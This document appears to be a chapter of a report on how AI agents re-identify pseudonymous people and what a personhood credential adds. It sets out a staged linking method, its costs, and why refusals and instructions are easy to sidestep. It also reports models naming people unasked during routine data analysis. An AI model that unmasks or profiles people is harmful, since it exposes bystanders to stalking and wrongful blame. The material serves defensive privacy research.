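In November, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on 15,136 peer reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference, ICML. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. The researchers had them because one of the team, Hal Daumé III, had co-chaired the conference's programme committee. Claude Fable 5.2 saw one review at a time, without web access or a list of reviewers, and named the right reviewer for 55% of them. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI gives the results for the other models in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026): 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fable 5.2 also named the right reviewer for 56% of 398 private reviews from other conferences.

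Style probably doesn't account for all of the model's accuracy, since a review also shows what its writer specialises in. When the model named someone for every review, it was wrong for 45% of them. Accuracy was higher for people who had more writing that the model had probably seen in training. The researchers could predict accuracy by giving a model someone's name and asking how well it knew them, which would help an attacker decide which answers to trust.

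The result matters most for people who write a lot under their own names and occasionally without them. Ruth has published nothing, so a model has no named writing to compare with her posts. She might still have a problem if she also had a busy Reddit account. According to 一水, the researchers extended their tests to Reddit. A model that recognised her there would add everything in that account to her profile, even without learning her name.

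### Rewriting the text

Deleting names and places from a text before posting it is not enough to hide personal facts about the writer. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments from their 2023 study through a Microsoft tool that masks names, places, dates, ages and organisations, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86% to 55%. Masking helped most where a user had stated a fact outright, cutting accuracy across the attributes by 41 percentage points, compared with only 8 points for the facts that human readers had found hardest to infer.

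A language model can anonymize text better than a masking tool because it can look for the same clues as an attacker. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), one model guesses the writer's attributes and explains its reasoning. A second model rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the two repeat this several times. On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 could infer 86.7% of the attributes from the original text, 66.3% after the Microsoft tool had masked it, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. In a study with 50 participants, people considered 93% of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, against 37% of the texts masked with asterisks.

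Rewriting hid small places better than large ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 inferred the right city in only 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. Hiding the city would help Ruth considerably, since knowing it cut her group by a factor of 30. But the attacker in the test was GPT-4, and Staab and colleagues warn that their method guarantees nothing against a more capable model or one with background knowledge. They also did not try to disguise writing style, which current models are much better at recognising.

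An attacker who already knows a little about someone can often find that person's record in a cleaned-up collection. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with patient descriptions from medical exam questions and real conversations with a chatbot. The attacker knew three facts about the person, reworded so that simply searching for a phrase wouldn't work. After three rounds of the rewriting method, the attacker still found the right record for 54% of the patients and 65% of the conversations. After Microsoft's masking tool, the figures were 79% and 82%.

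They also found that an attacker could recover 74% of a record's original information after masking, compared with 85% from uncleaned text, so masking achieved little. Rewriting reduced the figure to about 50%. A colleague who knows that Ruth had a seizure at work in March, was moved off the night rota afterwards and has two children might well recognise her post, even if a model had thoroughly reworded it.

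The strongest protection in the study came from *differential privacy*, which adds random noise while a model is learning from the records, so that no single record has much effect on what the model later writes. Xin and colleagues used it to generate new patient descriptions, and the recoverable information fell to about 10%. The quality of the text dropped sharply, and one description contradicted itself by saying that a patient was in good general health with nothing abnormal on examination, but had tenderness throughout his back and limbs and a growth in his abdomen. A model answering the exam questions did slightly worse with these descriptions (42%) than with no description at all (44%). The technique also replaces the original records with a new collection, which may suit a hospital that wants to share data but doesn't help someone who wants to post about her own life.

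## How often AI agents can name the person behind an account

After profiling a writer, an agent still has to find the person who matches the profile. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues published detailed measurements of how often language models succeed. Their systems found 3% to 67% of the people they were looking for, depending mostly on how much those people had written that also appeared elsewhere. None of the tests involved proof of personhood, so the figures show how exposed people are without it.

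The researchers tested three tasks. The first was to name the person behind an account, as someone trying to expose Ruth from her forum account would. The second was to start from a person's name and find the accounts they keep separate from it, as a stalker might. The third was to tell whether two pseudonymous accounts have the same owner, which would let an attacker combine what each one reveals.

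Checking the answers is difficult because researchers don't know who owns a truly anonymous account, and finding out would do the harm they are studying. Lermen and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways. They collected accounts whose owners had identified themselves, for example by linking to their LinkedIn page, and had a language model remove the link and anything else that led directly to the owner, such as website addresses and usernames on other sites. Employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues stayed in, because a search for one of those finds the employer or colleague, not the writer. They also split individual Reddit accounts in two and tested whether a model could match the halves.

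### Searching the open web

The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had put their LinkedIn page in their profile. They summarised what each user had written, removed the direct identifiers and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and abstained on 86, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. The cost was $1 to $4 per person. If the same rates held over 100,000 similar accounts, the agent would name the wrong person for about 7,400.

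The results on Reddit were weaker. Among 25 academics whose usernames revealed their real names, the agent got 13 right and 5 wrong, a precision of 72%. It also tried 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page on a software careers forum to get advice on their CVs, and named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly, a success rate of 25%. Lermen and colleagues think the careers group was harder because many of its members wrote about software jobs in general terms and rarely mentioned an employer or a project. Because the group was so small, the true success rate for such users could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 41%.

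### Scientists whose names had been removed

Unlike those people, the scientists in Anthropic's interview collection had not identified themselves in public. In December 2025 the company published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewing tool had conducted with professionals, 125 of them scientists, about how they use AI at work. It had first removed names and some other details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, using widely available models with web search and a few requests in ordinary language. Scientific papers usually have several authors, so a link to a paper may leave a handful of candidates, and Li could identify the interviewee in only some of the six cases. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. The agent proposed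 11 names, and the researchers rejected 2 that the transcripts contradicted, leaving 9.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, a third team (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also matched six scientists. Their agent used descriptions of methods and equipment to identify a research niche, found papers in that niche, and ruled out authors whose role or project dates did not fit. One interviewee had described a philosophy of research in nearly the same words as on a public profile. Neither team published names, so Ko and colleagues don't know whether their six are the same people as Li's.

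None of the three teams could fully verify its matches. They counted a match when public evidence fitted the transcript, but that evidence can also fit the wrong person if several people in a laboratory do similar work. Nine matches out of 33 interviews is 27%, but the researchers had picked those 33 because they contained useful clues. Out of all 125 scientists, nine is 7%. The rate would probably be even lower in most other professions, because scientists publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names, which nurses, for example, generally don't do.

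Ko and colleagues found a lower rate in ordinary chatbot use. They masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 revealing conversations with ChatGPT, and an agent with web search named one person, correctly. The conversations came from a group of at most 12 people whom the researchers knew, so they could check the answer. Most of the other conversations revealed only enough to place the writer in a broad group.

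### Matching one set of accounts against another

Agents on the open web are hard to study. The test groups are small, and it isn't clear how much of the success belongs to the model and how much to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks for each person in a fixed pool of candidates. It has four stages:

- *Extract.* A language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal.
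- *Search.* Software turns each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that similar summaries get similar numbers. It then shortlists the candidates closest to the target.
- *Reason.* A model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest match or none at all. In some of the tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
- *Calibrate.* Each proposed match gets a score for how likely it is to be right, and the attacker keeps only those above a chosen score.

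The Netflix attack of 2008 had the same outline, and Lermen and colleagues adapted it to their data for comparison.

| Task | People sought | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| From the earlier half of a Reddit account to the later half | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
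| From a general film forum to specialist ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

In the LinkedIn test, the older method had to work with 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages and employers, which was far from its intended use. The film test was much closer to that use, though a language model had to guess most of the ratings from what people wrote, and the older method still identified nobody at 99% precision.

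Most of the improvement at high precision came from the reasoning stage. In the LinkedIn test, search alone found 4.4% of people at 99% precision, and adding a model that read the shortlist raised this to 45.1%. The 45.1% may be too high, because the paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the same 89,000 candidates. At 90% precision the two figures are close, at 54.2% and 55.2%. At 99% precision the system would have made only four or five mistakes in about 450 answers, so a single error can change the result considerably. A reasonable range is 33% to 45%.

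For the Reddit halves, the researchers had a model compare proposed matches two at a time and choose the more plausible one. They used the results to rate every match, much as chess players are rated from their games. This raised recall at 90% precision from 47.8% to 67.3%. The method only works with a large number of proposed matches, so it would not help someone pursuing a single target. This gives an advantage to attackers who go after thousands of people at once, in addition to the lower cost per person.

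### How much overlap an agent needs

The film test shows most clearly that people are easier to find when their posts in different places have more details in common. The researchers took Reddit users who had posted both in its main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and gave the system only the films they had discussed. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, 23.2% of those who had mentioned five to nine, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Only 241 of the 9,781 users were in the top group, and nearly half were in the bottom one. The overall match rate was 8.5%, but it would be lower for all users of these forums, because the researchers left out anyone who had not mentioned the same film in both places.

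By this measure Ruth is fairly hard to identify, because her forum posts have little in common with her hospital's staff page. She would be much easier to identify if she had a second account, under her own name, where she wrote about the same shifts and children.

Recall falls slowly as the candidate pool grows. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. Across the whole range Lermen and colleagues tested, recall fell by about nine percentage points each time the pool grew tenfold. They extrapolated from this trend to estimate 45% recall among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. The Reddit halves, tested in pools of no more than 10,000, gave a lower estimate of 35% among a million.

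These are extrapolations, and the researchers warn that the Reddit estimate has large margins of error. A pool of 100 million is more than a thousand times bigger than any they tried. The reasoning stage can also only choose from the candidates that the search stage passes on, and when search was used alone, its recall fell from 47.6% to 26.6% as the pool grew over the same range.

### Whether the results apply to people who are hiding

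People who put a LinkedIn link on their Hacker News profile aren't trying to stay anonymous, and have probably written more freely about work than people who are. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their recall figures may be too high for real pseudonymous users. The split accounts avoid that problem, but two halves of one account resemble each other more than a main account resembles a second one opened to keep something private. The users were also unusually active, with at least 200 comments over three years or more.

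They are more confident that a well-calibrated system would not make more wrong guesses about ordinary people than about the people in the test, since it can always abstain. They may be right about the rate of wrong guesses, but in most of the tests the targets were in the pool. If many targets are not, fewer than nine in ten answers will be correct.

The researchers estimate that if only one in 10,000 targets had a match, the system would find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. This figure is very uncertain because the test had just 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to measure the error rate it depends on. In a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the system would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, it could attach a wrong name to only one of the other 999,900 accounts. But even a system that made no mistakes on the 5,000 test accounts could, within the usual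 95% confidence limit, be wrong about one in every 1,700. On a million accounts, that would mean about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones.

The models may also have seen some of the test material during training, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in most training data. Lermen and colleagues point out that results improved when the models reasoned for longer, which memory alone would not explain. A real attacker would also benefit from any such memory.

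### Naming people without being asked

Ko and colleagues studied a different risk, that an agent might identify someone while doing ordinary work. They first repeated two old cases. For the Netflix data, they gave an agent a few of a subscriber's ratings, with the stars and dates blurred, and asked it in plain language to find that person among 1,000 subscribers. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method.

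The gap is a little smaller than that, because the version of the old method that scored 56.0% allowed dates to differ by only 14 days, although the researchers had shifted them by up to 21. With 21 days allowed, it scored 60.2%. Claude 4.5 did no better than the old method, at 53.3%, and its results varied a lot from one sample to the next. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time. The main change since 2008 is that the attacker no longer has to write an algorithm.

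They also gave an agent 40 of the search histories that AOL published in 2006, after removing those in which people had searched for their own names. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. The researchers had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so ten out of 40 is a poor estimate of how often the agent could name the average AOL user. They may also have left some correct names uncounted because the public evidence has disappeared since 2006.

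In the InferLink test, a model received two small tables, one of named people and one of anonymous people, with exactly one person in both. In some versions the user asked only for a business analysis, for example whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In 77% of these cases, Claude 4.5 still identified the person who was in both tables, compared with 40% for o4-mini and 13% for GPT-5. When the user asked for any customer who appeared in both tables, the rates were 92% for Claude 4.5, 85% for GPT-5 and 48% for o4-mini.

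Each table had only ten rows, so the match was easy to find and the test provides little evidence about difficult cases. But it shows that an analyst who isn't trying to identify anyone can still end up with a name. A company that lets an agent work on customer records and supposedly anonymous data together should expect this.

### Newer models and real investigations

Lermen and colleagues used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which stronger models have since replaced. *Frontier models need only one text*, the November 2026 study of peer reviewers, also tested pseudonymous users. Claude Fable 5.2 named 26% of 860 users at least once. The answers were presumably usernames, since the researchers would have had no real names to check against. Across the study, Fable 5.2 did considerably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out less than two months earlier. Accuracy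 varied greatly between communities, and active members of niche ones were the most likely to be identified.

In the study, the strongest model was right almost every time it was confident, so an attacker could ignore the answers it was unsure of and trust the rest. This does not work with every model. DeepSeek's was the least accurate of those tested but reported the highest average confidence.

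In a December follow-up, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that starts with a person's name instead of an account, investigates them through public sources and compiles a dossier. In tests on consenting volunteers, it matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, three private investigators and the agent answered 88 set questions about seven volunteers. The investigators, who could use AI themselves, averaged 55% after about four hours, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70.

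Each full dossier cost about $100 and ran to some 12,800 words. The volunteers who read theirs estimated that a person would have needed a median of 30 hours to do the same work. The agent found evidence of an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships, and worked out a home address from the letters and number in a family's email domain. According to 爱范儿, it also found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for years. The agent was scored on questions about family, relationships and location, so its scores show how much it can add once it has a name, not how often it can unmask an account.

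Of the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full, 97% found at least one error, although on average they rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10. In one dossier, the agent identified a family's cat, which had a Facebook account, as the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. False statements like these are harder to spot in a long and mostly accurate document.

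Documented cases of people using agents this way outside a laboratory are much harder to find, which may only mean that few investigators announce them. Antipov (2026), in *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником*, reported on the Russian security site SecurityLab that Meta's personal assistant, Muse, links accounts, old usernames and public data faster than someone searching by hand. If so, an ordinary consumer product already has this ability. The campaign group Privacy International concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that intelligence agencies appear to use AI, almost entirely in secret, to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, probably including to map relationships and identify targets.

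### Refusals and limits on data

AI companies could train their models to refuse requests to unmask people, and could watch for customers who try. Lermen and colleagues think this might help a little but doubt that it can prevent attacks, because each step of their method looks harmless. The steps include summarising someone's comments, comparing two summaries and ranking a list, and many customers want these things done for other reasons. In the test on Reddit halves, models refused to summarise the comments of 83 users because the content was inappropriate, not because anyone was trying to identify the writers.

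InferLink supports their doubts. The models never refused when the request looked like business analysis. Even when the user asked openly for a match, their refusal rate was usually 10% or lower. The highest rate was 25%, for GPT-5, when the user named a target and the data consisted of places and times. Ko and colleagues suggest that this combination looks more like tracking someone, which safety training may discourage more strongly.

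They then added a standing instruction telling the agent not to link anonymous records to named ones. In ordinary analysis, the rate at which Claude 4.5 named people fell from 77% to 7%, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked about a named target, its naming rate fell from 98% to 3%, but its task completion also fell, from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's task completion fell much less, from 87% to 82%. Such an instruction would suit a company that gives agents to its own staff, but it would not stop an attacker, who can leave it out.

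Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse, and to test models for this ability before release, as they do for cyberattacks. According to 爱范儿, 42% of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. Companies can only monitor models that run on their own servers, and anyone can run an open model privately. But DeepSeek's open model had weak results, which suggests that companies still have some influence for now.

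People can also try to mislead the agent. One volunteer in the dossier study planted false information online, including a made-up girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper, a wrong birth year and home town, and altered internship dates. The agent noticed and wrote in the dossier that the person seemed to be deliberately confusing the record. Only the made-up girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost of the investigation by 5%.

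Websites can make it harder to collect their users' posts in bulk by limiting how fast outside software can request data, detecting automated copying and restricting large exports. These measures would work best against matching that needs a whole site's accounts, such as the 89,000 from Hacker News, and much less well against an agent that reads a few public pages about one person, as in the searches that cost $1 to $4.

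Reddit also cannot recall comments that people have already copied from the site. Lermen and colleagues took the comments for their split Reddit accounts from archives that anyone can download. Any limit Reddit sets now would protect only what its users write from now on, and the old comments could still be used for matching.

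## Estimating what a personhood credential adds to the evidence

An agent that re-identifies people from their old Reddit comments doesn't need a credential to do it. An assessor of a proof-of-personhood system therefore has to separate what agents can already do from the five things the system could add.

| What the system could add | In Ruth's case | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier shared across services | The number 7731 in the records of all three services | Services that pool their records, or a thief who has copied them |
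| One lasting account | A forum account that she can't abandon for a new one | Anyone who can read the forum |
| A pool with fewer decoys | A badge that separates her from the bots | Anyone who can see the badge |
| Disclosed facts | Her country, or the name of the issuer | The forum, and the public if the badge shows them |
| A path to a named record | The passport number she gave when she enrolled | The issuer, and anyone who can force or hack it |

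If a credential met both requirements set by Adler and colleagues, Ruth's three services would share no identifier for her, and the issuer could not trace a proof back to her enrolment. The credential would still lead to lasting accounts and fewer decoys, because both follow from limiting each person to one credential. The forum would normally also learn which issuer had issued her credential.

Everything can be roughly quantified except the risk from the enrolment record, which depends on what the issuer has kept and who can access it, not on how good an agent is at matching.

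### An identifier shared across services

Suppose someone has ten pseudonymous accounts on ten services, and an agent has a 5% chance of identifying the owner of any one of them. If nothing connects the accounts, the agent will unmask an average of 0.5 accounts per person. If all ten carry the same identifier, identifying the owner of one exposes them all. The chance that the agent fails on all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it has a 40% chance of exposing all ten, which raises the average to 4 accounts per person.

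The 40% figure treats the ten attempts as independent, which they probably aren't, because people who are careless on one account tend to be careless on others. In the extreme case, 5% of people are easy to name from any of their accounts and the other 95% from none. The identifier then adds nothing, because the agent could already name the careless people from a single account. The real figure could be well below 40%. It could also be higher, since an agent with a common identifier can read all ten accounts together, and a remark in one may explain a remark in another.

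The accounts probably also differ in risk. If nine accounts each have a 1% chance of exposure and one carelessly used account has a 60% chance (again, invented figures), the overall chance of exposure is 63%, nearly all of it from that one account. Ruth's workplace account is the extreme case because it is in her real name.

An identifier also spreads mistakes. If one in ten of the agent's answers is wrong, each account in the first example has about a 0.6% chance of getting the wrong name on its own, while the ten linked accounts have about a 5% chance. A bystander would then get the blame for everything on all ten accounts.

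Researchers seldom test how well records can be linked when they share an identifier, since the answer is obvious. Ko and colleagues banned hidden keys such as hashed email addresses from their InferLink benchmark because the keys would have made linking trivial. Systems with shared identifiers are easy to find, though. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital wallet containing verified identity data. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) proposes anonymous proofs based on these wallets and points out that websites could link a person's visits if the wallet simply showed them the data.

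### One lasting account

A service that allows one account per person, for good, also stops people from starting again. Everything they write then accumulates in one place.

The best evidence on how much this matters is the film test by Lermen and colleagues. Recall was 48.1% for users with ten or more films in common, 45 points higher than for users with one. In their LinkedIn test, shrinking the pool from 89,000 candidates to 1,000 raised recall by only 13 points. The tests used different data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the amount of revealing text in an account matters more than the number of candidates.

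Suppose a film fan posts under his own name on one site and under a pseudonym on another, and mentions the same ten films on both. If all his pseudonymous posts are in one account, the film test suggests a 48% chance that the system will match him. If he had spread them over five accounts, with two of the ten films in each, the chance for each account would be about 8.4%. The chance of at least one match would still be 1 − 0.916^5, or 36%, but each match would reveal only a fifth of what he had written. On average the system would connect 8.4% of his pseudonymous posts to his name, compared with 48% if he had used one account.

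The example probably exaggerates the difference. People who mention ten films in both places may be easier to recognise for other reasons, such as writing longer and more distinctive reviews. The top group also includes people who shared many more than ten films. The calculation for five accounts again assumes that the attempts are independent.

Starting a new account also protects people less than it used to. Lermen and colleagues' system reconnected about two-thirds of the busy Reddit accounts they had split in two, even with a year's gap between the halves. A credential that stopped such users from opening new accounts would remove little of their protection, because an agent could often link the new account to the old one anyway. It would also change nothing for the many people who choose to keep one account for years. People who write a lot but would have divided their writing among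 many small accounts would lose the most.

A system can avoid some of this by letting pseudonyms expire. In the ideal version of Porcelli's design, a person has one pseudonym per site for a fixed period, then gets a new one that the site can't link to the first. The site can still prevent anyone from holding two accounts at once, but it can't recognize people it has banned after the period ends. A service that wants to ban people permanently therefore has a reason to prefer pseudonyms that don't expire.

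### Fewer decoys

Bots make a linker's work harder in two ways, depending on whether they are among the accounts it is trying to name or among the candidates it is choosing from.

If they are among the accounts it is trying to name, they lower the prior match rate, π, because a bot has no real owner in the pool. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

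- TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match to whom the linker gives the wrong name.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match whom it names anyway.

The top line counts correct answers and the bottom line counts all answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 targets, using illustrative values of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.02 for the three rates.

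| π | Targets with a match | Named correctly | Had a match but got the wrong name | Had no match but got a name | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 2 | 18 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 900 | 360 | 18 | 2 | 95% |

The linker is equally skilled in all three rows, but in the first it has far more people to name wrongly than to find.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 500 are bots and 100 belong to people in the linker's pool. The forum starts requiring a credential and the bots disappear, so the prior match rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The linker still names the same 40 people correctly, but its wrong answers fall from 20 to 10, which raises its precision from 67% to 80%. Its list of names is now more reliable, although nobody on the forum has become easier to find. An attacker satisfied with 67% precision could instead lower the linker's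 threshold for naming someone, and it would name more people.

This estimate assumes that the linker is as likely to give a wrong name to a bot as to a human without a match. A bot that posts generic text is probably wrongly named less often, which would make the credential's effect smaller. A bot that copies a real person's posts might be wrongly named more often.

Bots can also be among the candidates, as when a stalker starts with a name and searches a site for that person's secret account. Removing half of the site's accounts would then help the stalker only slightly. In the LinkedIn test, results for the largest pool and the pool of 1,000 differed by 13 points. Getting from the largest pool to 1,000 takes about six and a half halvings, so each halving accounts for about 2 points. The line that Lermen and colleagues fitted to all their pool sizes, including very small ones, gives 2.7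 points per halving.

On most sites, a credential would remove much less than half of the accounts. Porcelli reports that more than 53% of web traffic in 2025 was automated, but much of that traffic comes from crawlers and other programs without accounts. Porcelli cites Meta's estimate that duplicates make up roughly a tenth of its monthly accounts and false accounts another 4%. Removing all 14% would add about half a percentage point to a linker's recall. Bots are more common on some other sites, but even if nine accounts in ten were bots, removing them would add only about 7 to 9 points.

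### Country, issuer and other disclosed facts

Disclosed facts can be compared by how many times each would halve the world's population, with each halving counting as one bit of information. Singling out one person among 8.3 billion takes about 33 bits, because 2^33 is a little more than 8.3 billion. A fact that applies to a share p of people provides −log2(p) bits, so rarer facts provide more. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), which tests whether language models respect limits on how precisely they describe someone, gives the example that revealing someone is 100 narrows the field much more than revealing they are 21.

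| Fact that a proof might disclose | Share of the world's people | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Holder is an adult | About 7 in 10 | 0.5 |
| Holder is German | About 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| Holder has an Orb-verified World ID | About 1 in 460 | 8.8 |
| Holder enrolled at an Orb in North America | About 1 in 7,500 | 12.9 |
| Malta issued the credential | About 1 in 14,600 | 13.8 |
| Holder enrolled at an Orb in an office where sixty people did so (invented example) | About 1 in 140 million | 27 |

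A proof that discloses its issuer can reveal a lot about the holder, even if it doesn't mention them. If each country has its own issuer, the issuer's signature reveals the holder's country, and people from small countries lose the most privacy. Just holding a credential that few people have reveals more bits of identifying information than being German does.

These figures are upper limits for two reasons. First, the linker may already have the information. Ruth's posts mention trams, exams and football in her own language, so a model has probably already inferred which country she lives in. If it had assigned 85% probability to the right country, confirmation would add only about a quarter of a bit. Second, the bits in the table can't simply be added up. Everyone who enrolled at an Orb in North America already counts as an Orb holder, so the two facts together are worth 12.9 bits, not 21.7.

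The linker must also be able to check the fact against its candidates. World doesn't publish a list of its users, so knowing that Ruth has a World ID would not help an outsider rule out any other nurses in her city. It would help World, or someone who had stolen its records.

When the linker doesn't know the fact and can check it, the pool results let us estimate roughly how much it adds to recall. Each bit halves the pool, which adds 2 to 2.7 points, so learning that a target is German would add at most 13 to 18 points. That estimate assumes the trend holds over a hundredfold change in pool size.

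A single disclosed fact had a much larger effect in a British test described in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026). The Office for National Statistics commissioned researchers to act as intruders and look for 50 people in anonymised records from a household spending survey. The intruders knew the people's addresses and that all 50 had taken part. At first they matched one person correctly. Then they used a code in the data for the small area where each household lived, and correct one-to-one matches rose to 14. In another four cases they narrowed the choice to a few records that included the right one. The code helped so much because they already had the addresses to compare it with. A credential that disclosed a district to a service that also held delivery addresses would create the same situation.

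### Running the same linker with and without the credential

These estimates all use numbers from tests that did not involve credentials. Running the same linker with and without credential data, at the same precision, would directly measure what a credential adds. No published study appears to have done this for any proof-of-personhood system.

It would not be difficult. The testers would need people whose identities they know, either volunteers who had agreed to take part or accounts split in two, as in the work of Lermen and colleagues. They could then examine the additions separately:

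- For a shared identifier, they would give the linker each volunteer's accounts in one bundle instead of one by one.
- For a lasting account, they would give it the same posts in a single profile or divided among several.
- For decoys, they would run it on a pool with the bots left in and again with them taken out.
- For disclosed facts, they would tell it the country or issuer and let it eliminate candidates who don't fit.

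The run without the credential should include whatever the service would otherwise collect. If the forum now asks for a phone number but would stop asking with the credential, that run should include the phone number, and the credential may reduce the linker's success. Some targets should have no match in the pool, so that the test can measure how often the linker reports a match when none exists.

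Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, made a similar comparison for web search. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew the right answers, and ran four models on them with and without a search tool. One model, Kimi K3, answered confidently on 39.4% of the interviews with search and 12.3% without it. More than 93% of its confident answers were correct in both cases, so the difference is a fair measure of what search added.

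The results for DeepSeek-V4 Flash also show why the testers have to hold precision constant instead of only counting answers. Without search, the model gave confident answers for about as many interviews as it did with search, but the accuracy of the answers it was most sure of fell from 99% to 55%.

Wen and Li also found that a model's final answer can omit what the model has found. When they instructed models to protect privacy, many stopped naming people, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its searches. A test of a credential should therefore examine the search results as well as the answers. If the credential's data made the model more cautious about naming people, the credential would look protective in a test that examined only the answers.

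Small effects need large tests. Suppose that recall is 55% without the credential and 57% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a test with different people in each group needs this many in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.02² ≈ 9,700

The LinkedIn test had 987 targets and measured recall at 54.2%, plus or minus about 3 points, so it could not have detected a 2-point change. Detecting a 10-point change would take only about 370 people in each group.

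Using the same people in both runs reduces the number of people needed, because only those whose result changes provide any information. If the credential let the linker find 4% of people it had missed and made it miss 2% it had found (invented figures), about 1,200 people would be enough. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, the two runs would cost between $2,400 and $9,600. A company that wants to sell its system to governments or large websites could easily afford this.

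Split accounts contain what people wrote before any credential existed, so even a very large sample can't show how a credential would change what they write. Someone who trusts the system might write more freely, while someone who distrusts it might stop writing about their health. Only a trial with volunteers who use the credential could measure these changes.

### The motivated intruder test

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, requires organisations to apply a "motivated intruder" test to data they believe is anonymous, to check whether a determined person could identify anybody in it. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this intruder as reasonably competent, willing to question people who might know the target, and able to use the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots. The intruder might be a journalist,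 a stalker, an estranged partner or a researcher trying to prove a point. For valuable data, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or would break the law. The guidance is under review following a change in UK law in 2025.

The organisation can run the test itself or hire outsiders, who may think of things its own staff would miss. The intruder has to be reasonably certain of the result, so a lucky guess does not count, but they don't need to learn a name. The ICO considers someone identifiable if an organisation can distinguish them from other people and treat them differently. By that standard, Ruth's forum pseudonym may already identify her to the forum, which can recognise and ban her, even if no agent could find out who she is.

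D'Entremont and colleagues ran a test of this kind in October and November 2026. EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with competing search engines after anonymising it. Alphabet paid for the study but had no part in designing it. Six researchers collected public information about 98,501 people, mainly speakers at conferences and other events, and used Google's Gemini models to help look for those people's searches in the data. Google checked their answers and found that they had correctly identified about 93 people, or 0.094% of their targets. Each identification took an average of three hours' work and €105, which the researchers thought was too little to deter anyone.

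The rate may be so low partly because the data had no lasting accounts. It contained groups of at most three searches, with nothing connecting the groups, while the 2006 AOL records linked each user's searches over three months.

The researchers also did less than some real intruders would, as they made no enquiries and didn't look for friends or relatives. In an earlier test on British census results, 59 of the intruders' 81 claims were about people they knew, and about half of the 81 were correct. Ruth's colleagues, who know about her seizure at work, may be a greater danger to her than a stranger with a better model.

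D'Entremont and colleagues concluded that the risk was insignificant because, at 0.094%, it was below the 0.47% limit they had set in advance. They reached that limit by adjusting a customary 5% for the security rules that recipients must follow, errors in the data and the possibility that five separate teams might try to re-identify people. Under some other assumptions, such as counting every uncertain match as correct, the risk exceeded the limit.

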